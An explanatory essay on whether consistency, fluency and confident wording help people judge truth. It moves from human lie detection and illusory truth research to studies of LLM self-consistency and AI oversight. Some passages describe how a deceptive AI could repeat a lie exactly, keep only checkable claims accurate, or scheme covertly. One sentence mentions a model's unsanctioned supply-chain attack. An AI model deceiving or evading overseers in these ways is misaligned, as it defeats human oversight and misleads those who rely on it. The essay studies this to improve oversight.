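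One result seems to favour the consistency heuristic. Readers' overall impression of consistency predicted whether a story was true, although none of the four components did. Hudson and colleagues suggest that a general impression might capture something that the separate counts miss. They may be right, but the result looks fragile. The coefficient for overall consistency was 0.11, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.12. The coefficient for repetitions was similar, at 0.12, but its interval ran from −3.54 to 3.78. The same readers rated both cues for the same 16 pairs of statements, so it is hard to see how the study could have measured one cue hundreds of times more precisely than the other.

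This result may be an artifact of the statistical model. The model adjusted for differences between the pairs of statements, but whether a pair was true or false was the same for every reader, so the adjustment could account for almost all the variation in truth. The readers' verdicts also followed their overall impressions closely, so if those impressions had been a useful guide to the truth, the verdicts should have been noticeably better than chance.

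### Bad cues or scarce cues

People may be poor at catching liars because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested both explanations by combining research on which behaviour people treat as deceptive with research on how liars behave.

Their results mostly favour the second explanation. Across 57 cues, better signs of lying also tended to influence judges more, with a correlation of 0.59. Where they could compare both within the same study, the correlation was 0.72. Judges were more likely to disbelieve someone who seemed incompetent or whose story was implausible. Eye contact was only weakly related to their judgements, even though people often say that liars avoid it.

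Hartwig and Bond then split judges' accuracy, measured as the correlation between their judgements and the truth, into three factors:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgements × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first factor is how well a statistical formula can predict from the available cues whether someone is lying, and the second is how well a formula can predict the judges' verdicts from cues. The third is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high if judges weight the cues in roughly the right proportions. Hartwig and Bond could not measure this correlation directly, so they inferred it from the other figures, assuming that whatever the two formulas did not predict was unrelated. With a more cautious assumption, they estimated it at between 0.73 and 0.86.

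According to the equation, if teaching judges about cues produced a perfect match, their accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23, or to about 0.27 if the match had started at 0.73. If judges also applied the cues with perfect consistency, their accuracy would reach 0.36, the limit set by how well the cues predict lying. Accuracy would rise to about 0.47 with no improvement in the judges if lying were as predictable from cues as the average subject of lens-model research on other judgements, for which the first factor is 0.80. Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend questioning people in ways that make liars and truth tellers behave more differently, instead of concentrating on training judges.

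Teaching Hudson's readers to count contradictions as the experts did would not have helped, because the experts' counts did not distinguish true stories from false ones either.

Judges can pick the right cues and still give them too much weight. Hartwig and Bond found that seeming internally inconsistent or ambivalent correlated at 0.49 with being judged a liar, but only 0.19 with lying. Averaged over all 57 cues, the link with judgements was almost three times as strong as the link with lying. Their equation's measure of how well judges' use of cues matches the actual signs of lying does not reveal this, because it depends on the relative weights of the cues and stays the same if a judge overreacts to all of them equally. Such a judge might rank statements as well as anyone and still be far too sure of her verdicts. Averaging may explain part of the gap, however. A typical study had 88 judges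 assess 16 people, and pooling many judgements removes individual quirks that would have weakened the cues' correlations with judgements.

The cues may be even weaker than these figures suggest. Levine (2018) points out in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* that effects in this field have tended to shrink as evidence accumulated. Higher vocal pitch is one of the more dependable cues to lying, but the difference between liars and truth tellers fell from 2.26 standard deviations in a 1981 meta-analysis to 0.21 in one from 2003.

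### When the liar is an AI

The repeating half of the hypothesis applies readily to an AI that misleads people on purpose. A chatbot normally processes the whole conversation before each reply, so it can repeat a false story exactly, without the effort a human liar needs to remember it. An overseer who asks "are you sure?" and gets the same answer learns little about whether the model is deceiving her.

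The idea that honest people reconstruct events from memory is harder to apply to AI models. A truthful model that answers a factual question is not recalling an event it witnessed. Its answers may vary because the wording of the question changed, or because the software chooses words partly at random. We therefore have no reason to expect a truthful model to drop and add details at the same rate as an honest person. Deceptive and truthful models may therefore differ in consistency, even though human liars and truth tellers have been found to be about equally consistent.

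Unlike a detective with a human suspect, overseers can also ask a model the same question in a hundred separate conversations, none of which contains the answers from the others. Accomplices questioned in separate rooms have to agree on a story beforehand, but copies of one model could tell the same lie without any contact, because they have the same training. A model that had to make up a lie on the spot might give a different one each time.

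Lie-detection experiments also differ from AI oversight because they compare lies with honest accounts, whereas an AI's false answers may be lies or mistakes. Asking a model the same question repeatedly may expose guessing, because guesses vary. A model that gives the same false answer every time would pass this test, and an overseer who took consistency as a sign of truth would trust it more than the guessing model.

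Checking a story against outside evidence differs from checking whether it contradicts itself, because a liar does not control the outside facts. But human suspects contradicted the evidence most when they did not yet know what the interviewer had. A model that can tell which of its claims an overseer will check could keep those accurate and mislead her about the rest.

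## Do fluent and confident answers seem truer than they are?

The readers in Hudson's experiment tended to believe stories that struck them as consistent, and part of that impression may have come from fluency. A coherent argument is easier to follow, and people often take that ease as a sign of truth. But a claim can also be easy to read because the print is clear or because the reader has seen it before. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source. They may therefore trust a claim more for reasons unrelated to its content.

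### Clear print and repeated claims

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in strong blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students called the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. From this small difference, Reber and Schwarz drew the broad conclusion that anything that makes a statement easier to process will probably make it seem truer.

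Some later experiments produced larger effects, but a recent attempt to reproduce one of them failed. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment in which a sudden change from low to high contrast had made statements seem truer. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier. But neither the contrast nor the sudden change affected how true the statements seemed. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

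The evidence on repetition is much stronger. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the original experiment, which Hasher and colleagues published in 1977. In three sessions, people rated how true plausible statements seemed. Some were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Half the statements in the later sessions were repeats, and people rated these as truer each time they saw them. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

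*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that repeated statements seemed truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time. The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements, so repetition makes people more willing to believe statements but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

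People find a claim more believable when they see it repeatedly, and the second exposure adds the most. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later how true they seemed. The statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them, but each repetition added less. An AI answer that gives its conclusion at the start and again at the end provides a second exposure within a minute or two. It is uncertain whether this makes the conclusion more believable, because the research mostly concerns isolated statements and headlines, not long answers.

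Overseers also differ from most participants in these studies because their task is to judge truth from the start. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was 0.10 when people rated a statement's truth the first time they saw it, and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task instead. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no effect when people concentrated on accuracy. However, this protection seems to fade after about two days, and an overseer who approves everything without thinking may never have it.

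It isn't certain that repeated statements seem true because they are easier to read. Another explanation, referential theory, is that people judge a statement by how well its ideas fit together in memory, and repetition strengthens the links between those ideas. Ye and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible. If ease of reading is enough on its own, polished prose should make an AI's answer seem truer. But polished prose may do little for an answer whose content seems odd to the reader if the links between ideas matter more.

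### Why fluency can be a reasonable cue

People may rely on fluency because it usually works. Many factual questions have one correct answer and many wrong ones. Suppose that 40% of the people who mention the year a bridge opened get it right, and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong years. A listener will hear the right year four times as often as any wrong one, so the year that sounds most familiar is probably right. But if everyone had copied the same mistake, the familiar year would be wrong.

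*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) argues that people learn from experience to associate fluency with truth, and tested this by teaching participants the opposite. They judged easy statements, such as that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and were told after each one whether they were right. True statements always appeared in pale, harder-to-read colours and false ones in strong colours. When participants then judged harder statements without feedback, they were more likely to call the pale ones true. In another experiment, people who had learned to associate clear print with falsehood also became less inclined to believe repeated statements.

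Overseers might similarly learn to discount fluency in AI text. But Unkelbach's participants received feedback on every statement during training, whereas overseers who cannot check an answer may never find out it was wrong.

### Confident witnesses

People also tend to believe speakers who sound sure of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confident witnesses can lose this advantage when they make a mistake. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people judging two witnesses to a car accident at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

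*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) reports two further experiments, in which people chose between opposing witnesses. They preferred well-calibrated witnesses, whose confidence matched how often they were right. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. MacCoun and colleagues concluded that people trust confidence when they have nothing else to go on, but change their minds when they learn how well it predicts accuracy.

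This is a sensible way to treat confidence. Suppose a juror thinks a witness who says she is sure is equally likely to be careful or a bluffer. When they say they are sure, careful witnesses are right 95% of the time and bluffers 60% of the time. The juror should then give a confident statement about a 78% chance of being right. If the statement turns out to be wrong, the odds that the witness is a bluffer rise to eight to one, because bluffers make such errors eight times as often. Her next confident statement has only a 64% chance of being right. She would have lost less credibility if she had said she was unsure, since careful people are often wrong when they are unsure.

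The juror can make this correction only if she learns of the error. An overseer rating answers she cannot check cannot make it, so a model that is confidently wrong still benefits from sounding sure. Other information about reliability may sometimes substitute for a visible error. Lebensfeld, in an Arizona State University thesis, cites evidence that learning about poor viewing conditions reduces belief in highly confident eyewitnesses more than in moderately confident ones. For an overseer, the equivalent might be knowing that a model often fails on a particular kind of question.

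The confidence jurors see may also differ from what the witness first felt. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer could tell a hesitant witness that she had picked the right suspect, which would make her more confident the next time someone asked. By the trial, she might honestly identify an innocent person with great confidence.

The order of questions can change how confident a witness is. The Psychonomic Society's *The dark side of easy questions* describes six experiments by Michael and Garry. In the first few, people watched a staged crime, such as a tradesman stealing from a house, and then answered 30 questions about it. Some began with questions that people usually answer confidently, such as what the tradesman ate in the kitchen, and ended with hard ones, such as how many toothbrushes were in the bathroom. Others answered the same questions in reverse order. Both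 groups got about 20 right and underestimated their scores, but those who began with the hard questions underestimated theirs more.

Michael and Garry then showed other people the witnesses' average responses and confidence ratings. These "jurors" thought that witnesses who had started with easy questions got more answers right, and their estimates for the two orders differed by more than 10%. The witnesses' early confidence seems to have influenced how the jurors judged their later answers. Someone who asks a chatbot easy questions before hard ones might overestimate its accuracy for the same reason.

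### Assertive answers from AI

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording affects how people judge AI text. The researchers told several language models, including Llama 2, to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain style, and hid these instructions from the raters. In other versions, they varied how complex the language was. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

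The crowdworkers generally underestimated how often the text contained factual errors, and they did so more when it was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in text written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. These comparisons exclude refusals, which became much more common when the model was told to be cautious.

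The crowdworkers also overlooked a useful cue, the complexity of the text. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex text, but the crowdworkers' estimates did not change significantly with complexity, so they were not simply impressed by anything that sounded expert.

Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). As Hosking and colleagues point out, this could mean that raters reward assertiveness or that they perceive good answers as more assertive. Another of their tests suggests that general impressions influence how people judge facts. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. Raters may have decided an answer was bad and then assumed it contained errors, much as Hudson's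 readers may have judged a story false before finding it inconsistent.

The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are an imperfect standard. The models were also far weaker than current ones. Still, developers use ratings like these in training, so raters who favour assertive text could make later models more assertive.

### What the model knows and what people believe

Hosking's raters only said whether they thought an answer contained an error. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people estimated the probability that an answer was right, which shows more clearly how much they trusted it. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. The questions were either multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics and history, or trivia.

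The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users do not normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer relative to the other options. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "true". The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%.

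| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who thought they knew a subject well were not significantly better at judging the answers than people who did not.

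People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its multiple-choice questions right, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been too optimistic without misreading any of the explanations. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

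A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how sure the model's answers sounded ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether they came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had between 24 and 34. People trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with none (57%).

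Expressions of certainty strongly affected people's estimates of the model's accuracy. They were almost useless as cues in this experiment, because the researchers had paired each question with all three levels of certainty about equally often, whatever the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. The wording people had relied on throughout was a valid cue in these cases, so their estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

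Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence helped people tell which answers were doubtful, but it did not help them find the correct ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Such wording would be more useful to an overseer who can reject a doubtful answer or send it to an expert than to one who has to supply the right answer.

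### When errors are plausible and good prose is free

More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the rest may be harder to notice. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several anonymised models in three rounds. They report that errors shifted from plain factual mistakes towards distortions of meaning hidden by fluent writing and plausible citations. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written but wrong answers. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring methods between rounds, so it is hard to know whether denser tasks caused the change.

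Overseers may catch a smaller share of a newer model's errors and still accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose an older model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, ten of them obviously, while a newer one gets eight wrong, only one of them obviously. An overseer who notices only obvious errors will catch half of the older model's mistakes and an eighth of the newer one's, but she will accept seven wrong answers instead of ten. Her review now catches one error instead of ten, which matters most if someone is counting on her to catch the errors the model still makes.

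Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that getting information from chatbots instead of search engines makes this problem worse. A search engine gives users several documents to compare, while a chatbot combines its sources into one fluent answer. Users can then feel that they know something without having evaluated any evidence, a condition Quattrociocchi and colleagues call "Epistemia". They also claim that nothing inside a language model distinguishes true continuations from false ones. The results from Steyvers and colleagues count against this claim, since the models' internal confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But the argument about users doesn't depend on that claim, because a model may contain information about its own reliability and still write every answer in the same assured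 style.

Before language models, writing fluently about a technical subject took effort and usually some knowledge. Suppose that half the people who write about a drug understand it, and that 90% of them write fluently about it, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 75% of the fluent texts come from people who understand the drug. If everyone uses AI to polish their writing, all the texts are fluent and the figure falls to 50%. A reader who still assumes 75% is relying on a cue that used to be valid. The change also helps experts who write badly, because they no longer look ignorant.

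When all of a model's answers are equally polished, fluency cannot help an overseer choose between them, and it may not distort her choice much either. Hassan and Barber mixed repeated statements with new ones because they expected differences in fluency to make the illusory truth effect easier to observe. The polish could instead make her trust all the answers a little more, and an experiment that only compared polished answers with each other would miss this effect.

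## When is consistency evidence that an AI is right?

A model can answer every question with equal fluency but contradict itself on only some of them, so consistency might help an overseer tell right answers from wrong ones where fluency does not. Consistency helps if the model is consistent more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. An overseer asks it a question, then repeats the question in four separate conversations. When the first answer is right, all five answers agree 90% of the time. To judge how strongly this agreement supports the first answer, she also needs to know how often all five agree when the first answer is wrong. The table shows what happens over 1,000 questions if that figure is 30% or 80%.

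| | Wrong answers agree 30% of the time | Wrong answers agree 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree and are right | 675 | 675 |
| All five agree and are wrong | 75 | 200 |
| Chance of being right if all five agree | 90% | 77% |
| They disagree, and the first is right | 75 | 75 |
| They disagree, and the first is wrong | 175 | 50 |
| Chance of being right if they disagree | 30% | 60% |

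Bayes' rule gives the same results more directly:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. If a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that its answer is right start at 3 to 1. If right answers agree 90% of the time and wrong answers agree 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio for agreement is 0.90/0.30 = 3, so agreement raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If wrong answers agree 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, and the odds barely change. Disagreement has a ratio of 0.10/0.70 in the first case and 0.10/0.20 in the second, which lowers the odds to 3 to 7 and 3 to 2, respectively.

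The two models are equally accurate, but the one whose wrong answers usually agree would look more dependable, because its answers agree on 87.5% of questions, compared with 75% for the other. Its agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. To discover this, someone has to test the model on questions with known answers, because an overseer can't tell from its consistency alone.

### Agreeing witnesses

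Philosophers have studied a similar problem with witnesses. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, even if each account would be weak evidence alone. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) examines the two conditions this requires: the witnesses must be at least partly independent, and each must have some reliability.

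Likelihood ratios show why both conditions matter. Suppose a suspect has a 10% chance of being guilty, and each witness is three times as likely to accuse him if he is guilty as if he is innocent, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the witnesses are independent, their ratios multiply, so one accusation raises the chance of guilt to 25%, three raise it to 75% and five to 96%. If the witnesses are just as likely to accuse an innocent man, each ratio is 1, and any number of accusations leaves the chance at 10%. This is what Lewis meant when he said that agreement can amplify credibility but not create it. And if four of the five witnesses only repeat what the other one said, the chance of guilt is 25%, the same as with one accusation. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) describes sources that act in unison as indistinguishable from a single source.

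Two witnesses are independent if, once we know whether the suspect is guilty, learning what one said does not change how likely the other is to accuse him. Independent witnesses may still agree often, because they are describing the same facts. According to Olsson, a little influence between witnesses weakens the effect of their agreement without cancelling it.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed with Lewis, arguing that agreement could make a story credible even if no witness was credible alone. Olsson generalised an argument by Michael Huemer to prove that this is impossible if the witnesses are independent in the sense just defined. Huemer later pointed out in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that his objection relied on that definition. Without it, BonJour can be right. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects is guilty. There is a 10% chance that both witnesses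 always tell the truth, and a 90% chance that both are liars who each name an innocent suspect at random. A single accusation is worthless because it is right 10% of the time, the same as a random guess. But if both witnesses name the same person, there is a 50% chance that he is guilty, because two liars would agree only one time in nine.

Agreement is informative in that example because the liars tend to name different men. If both had tended to name the same innocent man, their agreement would not have been evidence of his guilt.

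An AI's report usually contains many different claims that fit together, and this kind of consistency is harder to assess than several sources making the same claim. Olsson observes that a well-made novel may be more coherent than reality. Even with independent sources, a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann compared two sets of three claims that were equally probable before anyone reported them. When the sources were highly reliable, the first set had a 65% chance of being entirely true and the second had 61%. When the sources were less reliable, the order reversed, with 15% for the first and 17% for the second. An overseer therefore can't tell which set to believe from coherence alone, without knowing something about how reliable the source is.

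### Repeated answers from one model

Asking one model a question five times is more like interviewing one witness five times than interviewing five witnesses, because the answers all come from the same parameters and training data. Repeated sampling shows how likely the model is to give each possible answer. If it gives the wrong date for a treaty 98% of the time, five samples will probably all contain that date, and 500 will only confirm that the model usually gives it. Five independent sources would be far more informative. If each were right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and neither answer was more likely beforehand, their unanimous answer would be right 99.6% of the time.

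Researchers first used repeated sampling to improve answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) credits a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues with introducing the method, called self-consistency. A model works through a problem several times, and the software returns the most common final answer, so an occasional error is outvoted. Developers later began to treat the degree of agreement as a measure of confidence, for instance to decide when to pass a question to a more expensive model.

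Counting identical answers doesn't work well for free text, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this by grouping answers that imply each other. It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. A model that gives a boiling point of 78 °C in seven attempts and 87 °C in three has an entropy of 0.61. If it gives 78 °C all ten times, the entropy is zero, whether or not 78 °C is right.

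In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that this method misses. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from other errors well. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, where chance is 50%. This is largely true by definition, since the researchers had selected errors with no variation in meaning. Their tests of small classifiers, trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity, are more informative. The classifiers did not rely on repeated answers, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors.

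Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, repeated agreement will add less information as models improve. Suppose an older model gets 40 questions in 100 wrong and a newer one gets 15 wrong, with ten self-consistent errors each. Both repeat their right answers 90% of the time. Agreement then raises the chance that the older model is right from 60% to 84%, but the chance that the newer one is right only from 85% to 88%. An overseer would still be right to trust the newer model more, mainly because it makes fewer mistakes.

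Ding measured how well agreement between answers predicts accuracy, using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. The questions were competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions with four options from GPQA Diamond. Accuracy rose with agreement for every model and type of question, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

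On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer in those cases was right 52% of the time, compared with 48% accuracy on the questions overall. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, close to the pessimistic case in the worked example. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, strong agreement raised the chance of a right answer from 58% to 72%, a ratio of about 1.9. In a smaller test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised the chance from 63% to 80%. These models are older than the best current ones, and some of the official answers may be wrong, but the differences between the models show that one model's likelihood ratio may not hold for another.

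Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions tested, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Repeating a question word for word, with the options in the same order, can therefore overstate a model's confidence in an answer. Rewording the question helps to expose this, but some errors persist. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that errors which persisted across different prompts were harder than others to detect and correct.

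A model can repeat an error even when it has the right information. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty although they had the information to answer correctly, and that existing remedies did little to prevent this. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how the researchers measured certainty.

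### Agreement between different models

A second model can catch mistakes that the first would repeat. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which one model consistently gave the same wrong answer, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Adding information from a second model's internal activity also made their classifiers better at detecting these errors.

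Other research found much more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Kim's 60% isn't directly comparable with Tan's 9.6%, because it leaves out questions that either model got right, whereas Tan's figure includes questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently. Multiple-choice questions also limit how many different wrong answers are possible.

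Whether consistency is evidence of a right answer also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve each problem separately, then used their consensus to choose among 12 answers that one of them had generated. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this method chose a right answer for 17, which was every problem where at least one of the 12 answers was right. Taking the most common of the 12 chose a right answer for 11. On graduate science questions, the advantage was too small to be statistically significant. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the competition problems, 3% of the science questions and 14% of the questions in a broader multiple-choice test. The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are many different wrong answers the models could give.

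Liu also provides a formula for how often an entire panel will make the same mistake. Suppose four models are each right 75% of the time and, when wrong, each has an 80% chance of choosing the same tempting answer. All four are wrong on 0.4% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 4.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. A unanimous answer is right 99.5% of the time in the first case and about 96% of the time in the second. Unanimity is still strong evidence in this example, but a unanimous answer is wrong about eight times as often as it would be if the errors were independent.

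A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) measured an average of 0.285 among seven models and estimated that the seven were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Their most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.3% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that the majority answer of 15 models was right less often than the best model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting may also have done badly because it gave weak models as much influence as strong ones. When Nee and colleagues weighted the votes by how reliable each model had been on other questions, accuracy rose to 96.2%. Weighting votes this way requires questions with known answers, which an overseer may not have.

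### Contradictions, challenges and outside evidence

A contradiction within an answer is a sign of error, although the main conclusion may still be right. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can easily give a false answer that is consistent. Suppose 5% of wrong answers contain a contradiction, compared with 1% of right ones. Finding a contradiction then divides the odds that the answer is right by five, while finding none multiplies them by only about 1.04 (0.99/0.95).

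A model's approval of its own answer may also be weak evidence that the answer is right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something that met a condition, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then to judge whether it did. The models that endorsed their own work more consistently also tended to reproduce more mistakes from a set that doctors had verified. But a model's consistency on a particular concept did not predict how many mistakes it made about that concept. The result is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency, but it doesn't help an overseer find the model's wrong answers. The study also tested only ten models, and some may have scored as consistent because they tend to say yes.

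When a user challenges an answer, how the model responds to both good and bad corrections matters. Nee and colleagues examined what happened when someone suggested a wrong option to a model that had answered correctly, or the right option to one that had not. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio, estimated from their results, when a model rejects the suggestion. The estimate assumes that the suggestion is right whenever the model is wrong, as it would be if only two answers were plausible.

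| | Abandoned a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Likelihood ratio if it stands firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 80% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 32% | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 36% | 0.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% | It never stood firm |

GPT-4o mini abandoned right answers least often, but it also rejected most good corrections, so its keeping an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Gemma gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, so an overseer should trust its answers slightly less when it does not change them under challenge. These are older or small models, and current ones may respond differently.

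Outside evidence can be much more diagnostic than consistency, as it was with human liars, because a wrong claim will often fail the check however many times the model repeats it. If a court's website confirms 95% of a model's true claims about rulings and 5% of its false ones, the likelihood ratio is 19. Confirmation then raises the chance that a claim is right from 75% to 98%. But the source must be independent of the model's error. If the model learned a false claim from a website, finding the claim there doesn't confirm it. An overseer also learns little from a successful check about the claims they did not look up.

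### When AI systems do the research

Overseers may soon have to judge whole bodies of AI-written research, where shared errors are harder to see than in answers to a single question. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next generation of AI is safe. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The papers might all depend on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, even though they look reassuring together.

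A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. A reader who counted the papers as ten independent findings would be far too confident that the model is not scheming, even if every paper reported its results accurately.

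Bowkis and colleagues point out that findings can be correlated because the agents share weights and training data, because human reviewers share biases, or because the studies share methods and assumptions. Human research has some of these problems too, but they expect AI findings to be more correlated and more numerous. Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent chooses the papers, the overseer has to trust its choice. Their argument is a prediction about future research, not a measurement, but the work on shared errors makes it plausible.

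### How models differ from witnesses

A witness usually remembers her first interview during the second, so her answers may agree because she is repeating herself. An overseer can avoid this problem with a model by asking it again in a new conversation. But the overseer can also make a model more consistent just by changing a setting. Nee and colleagues ran three small models with the randomness in their choice of words turned off. Each model gave the same answer in all three attempts on more than 99% of questions, but the models' accuracy ranged from only 65% to 79%.

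A witness's new details are often accurate because a new question can prompt her memory. A model has no such memory to prompt, so its later additions may not be as reliable. Its mistakes may also come from misconceptions common in its training data, which other models may have learned too. Two people who saw a robbery from different places are more likely to make different mistakes.

Finally, a witness testifies about something that has already happened, while an overseer often wants to know what a model will do. A model can describe its conduct the same way every time and then act differently. Consistent answers therefore cannot rule out conduct like the unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain that Claude Mythos 5 pursued, which AISI examined in October 2026.

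## Do people checking AI answers overweight consistency?

A contradiction in an answer should lower an overseer's trust considerably, but the absence of one should barely raise it. Kim and colleagues at Princeton and Microsoft studied how people respond to both. They watched a few people use ChatGPT, then ran an experiment using answers they knew to be right or wrong and explanations they knew to be consistent or self-contradictory.

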